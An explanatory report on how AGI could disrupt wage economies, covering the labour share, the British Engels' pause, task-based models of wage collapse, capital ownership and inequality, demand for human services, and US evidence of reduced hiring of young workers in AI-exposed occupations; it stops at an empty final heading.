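# Economic disruption by AGI and how the people it harms could be compensated or protected

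## What does a wage economy depend on, and what would AGI change?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people can. If companies build it and use it widely, many people could lose the wages they live on, and governments, lenders and pension funds could lose the money they receive from those wages. Proposed remedies range from longer unemployment benefits to public ownership of AI companies. Forecasts of the damage vary widely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites economists' scenarios that range from a modest rise in productivity to a doubling of output with a collapse in wages (Anthropic, 2026). In its policy framework, Anthropic warns that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor".

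### What counts as AGI

Developers do not agree on a definition of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists several, including OpenAI's, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind's, which refers to AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system could meet Google DeepMind's definition and still be unable to fix a leaking pipe. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately excludes motor skills and warns that its measure does not directly predict automation. By contrast, Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, mean AGI "including full robotics". *Physical AI* (2026) uses "physical AGI" for a machine that handles unfamiliar problems in the physical world about as well as capable people do, and treats it as the field's ultimate goal.

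Software-only AGI could do the work of an accountant or a programmer. AGI with robots could also do the work of a roofer or a cook, which would leave wage earners far fewer jobs to move into.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the main criticism of defining AGI by its effect on work is that economic value is not a cognitive property, so the definition mixes what a system can do with whether anybody finds it worth using. An AI may be able to do a job but go unused because the law reserves the job for a licensed person or because the AI costs more than the person. Some forecasters therefore ask only whether AI could feasibly automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, regardless of what employers choose. The economic definition is still the useful one for a question about lost wages, as long as ability and adoption are treated separately.

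In December 2026 the strongest models come close to software-only AGI by some measures and fall well short by others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, that model fills in online forms, updates customer records and drafts research summaries. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, counting only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. When Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the model could run the business. The models do worse when their work is judged by a workplace standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. The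 two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models the same way, and none met the standard for employees. But AI is improving quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as the paid professional did. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, before the newest models came out.

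### Where a salary goes

A claims handler at an American insurance company might, for example, earn $5,000 a month before tax. Her employer pays another $1,200 in payroll tax, health insurance and pension contributions, so she costs the company $6,200 a month. These numbers are invented, but the kinds of payment are ordinary.

| Per month | Where it goes | Who counts on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,500 | Rent or mortgage | A landlord, or a bank that lent against decades of future pay |
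| $1,800 | Shops, transport, restaurants, household bills | The people who work there, and governments that tax sales |
| $300 | Savings and debt repayments | Banks and card companies |
| $600 | Income tax | Federal and state budgets |
| $800 | Payroll taxes, half from the employer | Mostly today's pensioners and their medical care |
| $500 | Workplace pension, $200 from the employer | The handler herself in old age |
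| $700 | Health insurance, $600 from the employer | Her family, and the hospitals that treat them |

Suppose the insurer replaces her with an AI service that costs $1,200 a month. If she finds no other work, every line of the table shrinks or stops, including those that support people she has never met. Her mortgage and her family's need for medical care stay the same, but she loses the health insurance that came with her job. In a country that funds health care through general taxation, she would keep her coverage and the public budget would bear the loss.

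The $5,000 that the insurer saves goes to shareholders as profit or to policyholders as lower premiums, and the AI company may take some of it by raising its price. The recipients also spend money and pay taxes, though not necessarily as much or in the same town. Banks, treasuries and pension schemes can easily absorb one lost salary, because most other workers are still paying in. Absorbing the losses would be much harder if a large part of the workforce lost its pay within a few years.

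Her job also gives her some power, because the company has to find and train a replacement if she quits, and claims pile up if all the handlers strike. Trammell and Ho describe an argument that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because city life and literacy made it easier for large groups to strike when elites denied them political representation. A worker whom software can replace overnight has no such leverage. As counter-evidence, Trammell and Ho point out that developed countries already make large transfers to elderly and disabled people whose labour the market values little, so support may continue even if workers lose their leverage.

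### How a country can grow richer while its workers lose

Economists divide national income into a labour share, the part that people receive for work, and a capital share, the part that goes to owners of assets as profit, interest and rent. (Historians often count the rent of land separately.) Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, writes the labour share as

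labour share = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price level of what the economy produces and Y its real output. The right-hand side is the real wage divided by output per worker. If output per worker grows by 50% and the real wage by only 20%, a labour share of 60% falls to 48%. Workers in that country are still better off than before. But if output per worker doubles while the real wage halves, the share drops to 15%. Average income has doubled, and anyone who owns nothing and lives on a wage is half as well off.

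Which of these happens depends a good deal on whether the machine is a complement or a substitute. Software that drafts a claims handler's letters, so that she settles twice as many claims, is a complement because it makes an hour of her work more valuable. Software that settles the claims without her is a substitute. But a complement can also reduce the number of jobs, since an insurer with a fixed number of claims needs only half as many handlers once each is twice as fast. Displacement means losing a job, or the chance of getting one, because a machine does the work. It affects both the handlers the insurer no longer needs and the graduates it no longer hires.

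Under the strictest test, named after Vilfredo Pareto, a change makes a country better off only if it harms nobody and helps at least one person. Almost no new technology passes. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

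The claims handler shows how the looser test works. Suppose she finds a new job in which her pay and benefits cost the employer $3,700 a month. She and the people who depend on her salary lose $2,500, while the insurer's owners and customers gain $5,000, so they could cover the loss and keep $2,500. If she finds no work, the loss is $6,200 and the change fails the test unless her free time is worth the $1,200 difference. The insurer saves money either way, but the country gains only if she goes on to produce something else or the AI does more than she did. AGI could plausibly do so much more that the change would easily pass the test even if she never worked again. This suggests that compensation would be affordable, but not that anyone would pay it. The test also treats a dollar to a wealthy shareholder as equal to a dollar to a family behind on its rent, which many critics reject.

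Compensation makes up for a loss after it happens, while protection prevents or limits the loss beforehand. Similarly, redistribution taxes income after people earn it and transfers it to others, while predistribution changes in advance who owns assets or what kind of technology companies build. An example of predistribution is Anthropic's proposal for every American to have an investment account that could hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic concedes that such accounts grow too slowly to offset permanent job losses that come soon.

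### The Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution is the standard historical case of wages lagging behind economic growth. The economic historian Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the episode after Friedrich Engels, who published his account of the English working class in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose 12%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output, with the real wage up 123% and output per worker up 90%.

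Allen explains both phases with one mechanism. The new technology raised the demand for capital, and the return on capital rose from near 10% to more than 20%. Owners saved and invested part of their profits. By about the middle of the century this investment had caught up with what the technology required, and from then on wages rose along with productivity. Some workers did much worse than the average. In a later paper, Allen (2017) argues that many workers' incomes fell outright as machines destroyed handicraft manufacturing, and that average wages did not rise until that sector was gone, which took a long time because it was so large.

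Other historians dispute most of these numbers. Crafts recalculates the growth in output per worker from Allen's own sources and gets 39%. He also notes that wages grew 18% when measured with Allen's preferred price index, which narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 21. Two other wage series, one by Gregory Clark and one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, show rises of 46.5% and 35% over the same years, which would close or nearly close the gap. But Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

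His more serious objection is that a worker's standard of living depends on the prices of what households buy, while the labour share depends on the prices of what the country produces, and British exports such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper very quickly. Using the prices of what Britain produced, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits also took a bigger part of national income, at the expense of landowners. The population grew so fast between 1770 and 1820 that, on earlier patterns, real wages should have fallen by about a quarter, so a small rise was a fairly good result. Crafts concludes that economists who want a precedent for technology badly damaging labour's share "must look elsewhere".

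The correction seriously weakens the claim that capitalists gained at workers' expense, but it does less damage to the claim about living standards. Even in Crafts's tables, output per worker grew 1.6 times as much as workers' purchasing power between 1770 and 1840, a period longer than most working lives. Both historians' figures are averages, so they don't show how particular groups, such as hand weavers, fared.

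### From one trade to nearly all of them

The power loom could only weave. People still had to build and tend the looms, sell the cloth and keep the accounts, so a weaver's children had other work available even if the weaver did not. In Allen's model, wages eventually recovered because machines and workers were complements overall. Once there was enough capital, adding more made labour more productive and raised wages. AGI would weaken that link because it could do both the old jobs and the new ones. Economists' models differ on whether wages would then fall.

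*AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts AI, which increasingly replaces thinking, with earlier machines, which mostly replaced physical effort and complemented thinking. AI can also be copied almost instantly and run in many places at once. A mill owner who wanted another hundred looms had to wait for someone to build them. But an insurer whose AI settles one claim well can use it to settle all of them as soon as there is enough computing power, although reorganising the company around it may take years.

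With software-only AGI, the claims handler could retrain as an electrician or a nurse. So could many other former office workers, and their competition might push down pay in those jobs. If AGI could also operate robots, fewer of those jobs would be available. Anthropic's framework distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles again, from a lasting fall in demand for human work. Britain's shock was temporary, though wages took a very long time to catch up. In such cases, governments can provide temporary support and withdraw it as jobs return. A lasting fall in demand would need permanent support, and Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could then make things worse by tying income more tightly to employment just when people need income from elsewhere.

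## Would wages fall if machines could do all human work?

Economists usually study this question with a task model, which divides work into many small tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In most such models, automation can raise wages for a long time if some necessary tasks still need people. Once machines can do every task, wages stop growing with the economy. They may also end up lower than they are today, depending on assumptions that economists dispute.

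### How automating some tasks can raise wages

Suppose 100 workers make a single product, and each unit requires ten tasks that each take one worker a day. With ten workers on every task, they make ten units a day, or a tenth of a unit each. If cheap, plentiful machines take over five of the tasks, the workers move to the other five, 20 to a task, and output doubles. When machines can do nine tasks, all 100 people work on the tenth and make 100 units a day. Nothing gets finished without them, so employers bid up their pay to as much as one unit a day, ten times what they earned at the start. Once machines can do the tenth task too, output no longer depends on the number of workers, and an employer will pay a person only what a machine would cost for the same job.

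Wages can also fall before machines can do every task, if machines are in short supply. Suppose there are 100 workers and only 100 machines, each as productive as one worker, and the machines can do eight of the ten tasks. Spreading the workers and machines evenly puts 20 on each task. The two tasks that still need people take 40 workers, and the other 60 work alongside the machines on the other eight. Since anybody can switch tasks, all 100 workers earn what a machine earns, which is again a tenth of a unit.

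*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) derives the general rule that labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks machines can do reaches K/(K + L). Here L is the amount of labour and K the amount of capital, measured so that one unit of each does the same work. The threshold is 50% when there is as much capital as labour, and 91% when there is ten times as much. In the paper's example of the second case, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Workers therefore do better when investment in machines keeps pace with the number of tasks machines can do.

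### The wage ceiling

The claims handler in the earlier example cost her employer $6,200 a month, or about $39 an hour. If $5 of computing can do an hour of her work equally well, no employer will pay a person more than $5 for that hour. Working full time at that rate, she would earn about $800 a month, roughly half of what she spends on housing, even though her skill and experience had not changed.

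The ceiling on the wage for a job is the amount of computing the job takes multiplied by the price of computing. Better software and cheaper chips lower it. It can rise if other uses of the same chips become more valuable and push up the price of computing. The ceiling applies only where customers and the law treat the machine's work as equal to a person's.

A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. This principle, from the economist David Ricardo, holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can inspect 100 circuit boards or clean two rooms, while a person can inspect ten boards or clean one room. The robot is better at both jobs, but by a smaller margin at cleaning. A person who cleans a room frees half an hour of robot time, enough to inspect 50 boards. If an hour of robot time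 is worth $10, the robot's owner gains by hiring the person to clean at any wage below $5 an hour.

Such a wage exists as long as robot time is worth anything. But if robots become so common that an hour of their time is worth 20 cents, the cleaner can earn at most 10 cents. The principle does not guarantee that the wage will cover food or rent. It also leaves out the cost of employing someone, such as supervision and insurance, and if that cost exceeds 10 cents, the owner will not hire the cleaner.

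### When wages collapse and when they recover

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures, which differ in how quickly machines take over tasks and in whether any tasks remain.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
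| AGI in 5 years | Every task by year 5 | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks within a few years, with a long tail of harder ones left | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

Whether wages fall depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If some tasks are always too complex for machines, people can keep moving to those. If the human brain sets a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest.

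An endless list is not enough by itself, because automation can still outrun investment. In the version of the model with an endless list, wages grow for good only if

λg < (A − ρ − δ) / η

where λg is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year, A is productivity, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and η measures how reluctant people are to put off consumption. The right-hand side is the long-run growth rate of capital. With the values that Korinek and Suh use, it comes to 18% a year, far above the 1% in their business-as-usual scenario.

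With Korinek and Suh's values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds, and then stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Growth that fast requires machines to be able to build more machines without running short of anything. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually collapse even in the business-as-usual case. If a tenth of income goes to that resource, wages peak after about ten years.

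### Pay tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do all work, including physical work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which does not. Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because a fixed number of workers could not keep up with a growing economy.

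A worker's pay then settles at the value of the computing needed to replace her in the most computing-intensive task she can do. Supplementary work pays less than this, and employers may leave some of it entirely to people because so many workers are available that automation isn't worth the computing.

Wages stay positive in this model but do not rise with output, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo uses estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the computers that might exist in the long run. A few billion brains would add a negligible amount to that total. But his figure for existing computers is only 10^21, while eight billion brains come to at least 8 × 10^25. By these estimates, labour's share would approach zero only in the distant future, although good software may need far less computing than a brain does.

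Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the market must pay them at least that much as a group. Restrepo assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people also need land or energy, they have to outbid the owners of AI for them. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources too.

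This conflicts less with Korinek and Suh than it seems to. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing, and in Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after a collapse equals the wage in an economy where people do everything by themselves. Today's workers earn more than that because they already have machines to work with, and the guarantee does not protect that extra pay. It also covers only total pay, so some occupations could lose heavily while others gain.

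Wages also depend on how the transition happens. If a shortage of computing holds automation back, Restrepo finds that wages change gradually and workers have time to move. If computing is plentiful and software holds automation back instead, each breakthrough can suddenly cut an occupation's pay, while people whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn large but temporary premiums. After discussing the paper, one of the two economists behind Empiricrafting gave a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. The other would not commit to a view because so much depends on the transition.

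### Rising pay with a shrinking share

Before machines can do everything, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, gives the exact condition in a model where output y is

y = k^α [h^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

Here k is physical capital, α is its share in production, h is hours of labour, a is AI capital and φ is the productivity of AI capital. The exponent ρ, which is not the ρ used above, equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital. An elasticity of 2 means that when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI, firms raise the ratio of AI to labour by about 2%.

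Adding AI capital lowers the labour share if σ is greater than 1, and it raises the wage if σ is less than 1/α. Both happen at once when

1 < σ < 1/α

With α at 0.33, the upper limit is about 3. Yango sets σ at 2, holds physical capital and working hours fixed, and finds that 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, while the labour share falls by about 1%. More AI raises the wage by making each hour of work more productive and lowers it by replacing some labour. In this range, the productivity effect is larger.

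Yango considers a σ above 3 implausible because estimates for capital in general mostly lie between 0.4 and 1.3. Those estimates are based on machines that could not do most of what people do, and Yango notes that direct estimates for AI are scarce. AGI would by definition be a close substitute for labour, so σ would be very high, and the same model would then predict falling wages. The result therefore applies better to the years before AGI than to the years after it.

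The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect also covers those years. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at most 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that AI could profitably take over about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and cut the cost of each by about 14%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published values into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points per year, about ten times as much.

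Acemoglu based his inputs on what language models could do in 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that quality-adjusted American AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Acemoglu's figure is now mainly of historical interest, and it never applied to machines that can do all work. Restrepo, his frequent co-author, later applied the same kind of model to that case.

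### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to capital, living standards depend on who owns it. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing until a war or some other shock interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but probably right about a future with AGI. In the past, accumulating capital eventually raised wages, as in Allen's account of Britain, and lowered the return on each machine. These effects limited inequality, but robots that need no workers would remove that limit.

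Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, to estimate the possible effect on inequality. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for ownership of public shares. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But poorer Americans who own anything tend to own a house, which gains little from automation, while the rich own companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could reach 0.95, compared with a record of 0.63 in South Africa in 2014, and keep growing if the rich continue to save more and earn better returns than everyone else. They see steep, internationally coordinated taxes on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this.

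Their claim is about relative income. They grant that wages "may even be very high" in absolute terms. Some critics answer that vast fortunes would do little harm if everybody else lived well, but that reply works only if people without capital get enough income from wages or transfers.

Other critics doubt that today's owners would keep their position. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how humanity could lose control to AI step by step, replied to Trammell and Patel that AIs themselves would end up owning most capital, because they would understand new kinds of assets better than people do. Scott Alexander had raised other doubts in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an Astral Codex Ten post responding to an earlier essay by Rudolf Laine with a similar thesis. Alexander thinks voters would quite likely tax the fortunes of immortal plutocrats who no longer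 worked, since the economy would no longer depend on people's desire to get rich. He adds that very high returns would help small savers. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, a person who saved half of a $50,000 state payment would have $25 million a year later. The widest gap might then be between early savers and people born later.

These objections mostly concern politics and property law. If property rights last, taxes stay low and machines replace labour completely, extreme inequality is almost a mathematical certainty. Trammell himself has since questioned whether machines could replace labour completely, because customers may want some things only from a person.

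### Would people pay for a human being?

The economist Alex Imas has made the most detailed case that people would still pay for human work. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he defined the "relational sector" as goods and services whose value comes partly from a human's involvement. In *What will be scarce?*, he includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, as well as crafts and performance. He argues that as machines make other goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and spend more of their income on human attention, which stays scarce.

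Imas's historical model is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because people can eat only so much and spent their growing incomes on other things. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio is much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

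His experiments test the preference more directly. When Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-generated print by 21%. This is good evidence that people value human origin in art, but weaker evidence about childcare or nursing, where customers also care about safety, skill and cost.

Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild taste for human work could in theory keep labour's share high. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

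u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. The first bit of K is worth ten times as much as the first bit of L. But with five units of K and one of L, a little more human service is worth over five times as much as a little more of the machine-made good. If K keeps growing and L does not, nearly all spending eventually goes to people.

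Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Natural beaches and historical artefacts would stay scarce, as human services would. Enjoying a human service also takes time, and people give up more by spending their time this way as the alternatives improve. Some passengers already prefer a driverless taxi and would not take a human-driven one even if it were free.

His strongest argument is that new products keep drawing spending away from services performed by people. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. The share spent on singers is still close to zero, because people kept inventing products such as cars and smartphones. AGI would presumably speed up such invention. Joachim Hubmer's research on the United States is consistent with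 this argument. At any given time, richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share of income fell as the country grew richer.

Imas also cites Hubmer and concedes that labour's share may fall, but he claims that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy and employ many people. He argues that past growth favoured factory goods because most households were still too poor to pay extra for the human version, and that this may change once basic goods are very cheap. That is possible, but today's spending by the rich cannot establish it, because they are choosing among today's products. Trammell's argument about labour's share is stronger, though it is compatible with Imas's narrower claim about jobs.

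Neither argument guarantees good pay. Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI worked as well as a team of the world's best, or refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. In his model, a preference for human workers increases the computing power needed to replace them, which raises the limit on wages but doesn't remove it. Laws that reserve jobs such as judge or priest for people could do more to support wages. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible. Pay would also depend on how many people sought the remaining work. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans already working in the more relational sectors, and workers displaced from other sectors would compete with them for the same customers.

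## Which workers are bearing the cost first?

In the United States, the clearest losses so far fall on people in their early twenties who want office jobs that AI can partly do. Employers are hiring fewer of them, while older workers in the same occupations have mostly kept their jobs. Freelance writers and translators also seem to have lost work. Economists disagree about how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI, because the pandemic, higher interest rates and remote work disrupted the job market in the same years.

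### Fewer openings for young workers

The most closely watched evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over.

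Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who held an exposed job at the start, there are now 89, which is 19% fewer (the headline figure) than the 110 there would be if exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

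The gap stood at 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. It opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers who already had exposed jobs lost or left them less often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one partial exception, a study of Californian unemployment claims that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

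Another figure, 13%, is often mislabeled. It comes from the first version of *Canaries*, which used data to July 2025, and it measures how far employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, quote it as a plain decline in employment. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, then credits the figure to Atkinson and Yamco.

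Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, find a smaller effect in the government's monthly household survey. The share of 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Layoffs do not explain the drop, and unemployed young people from exposed jobs found work about as readily as others did. The change was among people entering the labour force, for example straight from college, whose chance of finding an exposed job in the first month fell by more than three percentage points from its peak in late 2023.

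Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026) reach a similar result with a different measure of exposure, based on the work tasks people actually use Claude for. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, with no such drop among older workers. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and it is not fully independent confirmation because it uses the same household survey. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau study, gives better support, using administrative records. It finds that job gains for early-career workers in exposed industries dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, compared with older workers in the same industries, though some of the trends had already begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

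### Is AI the cause?

Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, who may have been hurt by something other than AI, such as lost schooling during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample of firms it shrinks from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach.

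Interest rates look like a weaker explanation, since adjusting for them barely changes the result. A correction after pandemic overhiring does not fit well either. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, but by November 2022 they had returned to their old position relative to other jobs, and they kept falling for more than three years after that. Remote work is harder to rule out, because young people may be less useful to employers who cannot train them in person. Other researchers, using online professional profiles, find that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not find this in payroll data, and nobody has settled why the two sources give different results.

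The ADP sample also overstates the national pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in ADP's records and 2 in a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. The decline therefore looks real in office industries but uncertain elsewhere.

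The most direct evidence of AI's role comes from how people use it. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, and the effect gets weaker with each older age group. Occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with work they still do themselves show no such pattern. A general slump in graduate hiring would not obviously produce that difference, though the evidence is still correlational.

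### What happens at firms that adopt AI

If AI is reducing the hiring of young people, firms that use it should presumably hire fewer of them than firms that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) finds no such difference in Denmark. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) finds one in the United States, while *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) finds the opposite.

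| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Comparison group | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers who use chatbots, and workplaces that encourage them, in 11 exposed occupations | Similar workers and workplaces that do not, to December 2024 | No average effect on earnings or hours above 2%, and no change in hiring |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | 10,433 American firms that advertised a job for bringing generative AI into their work | Some 270,000 firms that did not | Junior employment about 9% lower after six quarters, with no break in the trend for senior staff |
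| Kharazian and colleagues | American firms that paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months running | Firms with similar AI spending that started later | Headcount up 10.2% and entry-level jobs up 12% over two years at the heaviest spenders, with no detectable change at the others |

The Danish study has the best data. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which is the best evidence that something other than AI caused the decline. But the records stop at the end of 2024, when chatbots mainly answered questions and drafted text. Comparing workplaces would also miss any effect AI has on both firms that use it and firms that don't. For example, a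 firm without AI may stop recruiting because it expects to buy AI soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that has it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that expectations about AI played a part. Junior hiring at the AI-adopting firms they studied began to fall early in 2023, sooner than automation usually affects employment. If managers overestimated what AI could do, they may later hire again.

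The two American studies are hard to reconcile. Both use employment data from Revelio Labs, which compiles online professional profiles, so their results probably differ because they identify adopters differently. One study uses job advertisements for AI specialists, which mostly identify large firms. The other, by Kharazian and colleagues, uses payments made through Ramp, a business-spending company whose customers are probably keener on technology than most. The heaviest spenders paid roughly $30 or more per employee each month, according to Ellison (2026).

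Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than others, and they try to allow for this by comparing early adopters with later ones. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Lichtinger and Hosseini replied that the evidence cannot show whether AI led to hiring or growing firms bought AI along with much else. This is a strong objection, because a start-up that has just raised money may subscribe to an AI service and recruit ten people in the same month, and comparing it with later adopters would attribute those jobs to AI. Even if AI did cause the growth, the firm may have taken customers from competitors that then shrank.

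The same doubts apply to data from Gusto, another payroll company. Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026) reports more hiring at small adopters, but no change in headcount at those with ten or more employees. A milder version of the objection applies to Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, since firms also choose when to advertise for AI specialists. But junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022, and the study compares junior with senior staff inside the same firm, which controls for anything that affects the whole firm equally. Their result is therefore better evidence about who gets hired than Ramp's is about whether AI creates jobs.

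### Why the national figures look calm

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Hiring had stalled but was far from collapsing. Earlier in the year, Fortune (2026) reported that the Budget Lab at Yale had found no unusual change in the mix of jobs Americans hold, and that people from occupations exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer. Anthropic's researchers also find no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. Their method would detect a rise of about one percentage point, so they would have seen a doubling from 3% to 6%.

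These figures are good evidence against mass layoffs but much weaker evidence about people whom employers never hired. The official unemployment rate counts only people who have no job, are available for one and have looked for work in the past four weeks. If the insurer in the earlier example keeps all its claims handlers but stops taking on 20 trainees a year, then of the 20 graduates who would have got those jobs, eight might work in shops or restaurants, seven might stay in education and five might look for an office job. Only the last five would count as unemployed. None of them would count as an unemployed claims handler, because the household survey records a person's most recent job, which for one of these graduates might be waiting tables.

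EIG (2025), an American think tank, similarly suggested that older workers might see AI coming and retire. Windfall Trust therefore treats unemployment as a late and incomplete measure and prefers hiring and labour force participation. The group missing from the unemployment figures is still small. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if every AI-exposed job lost among young workers had added one unemployed person, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points by September 2025.

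### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

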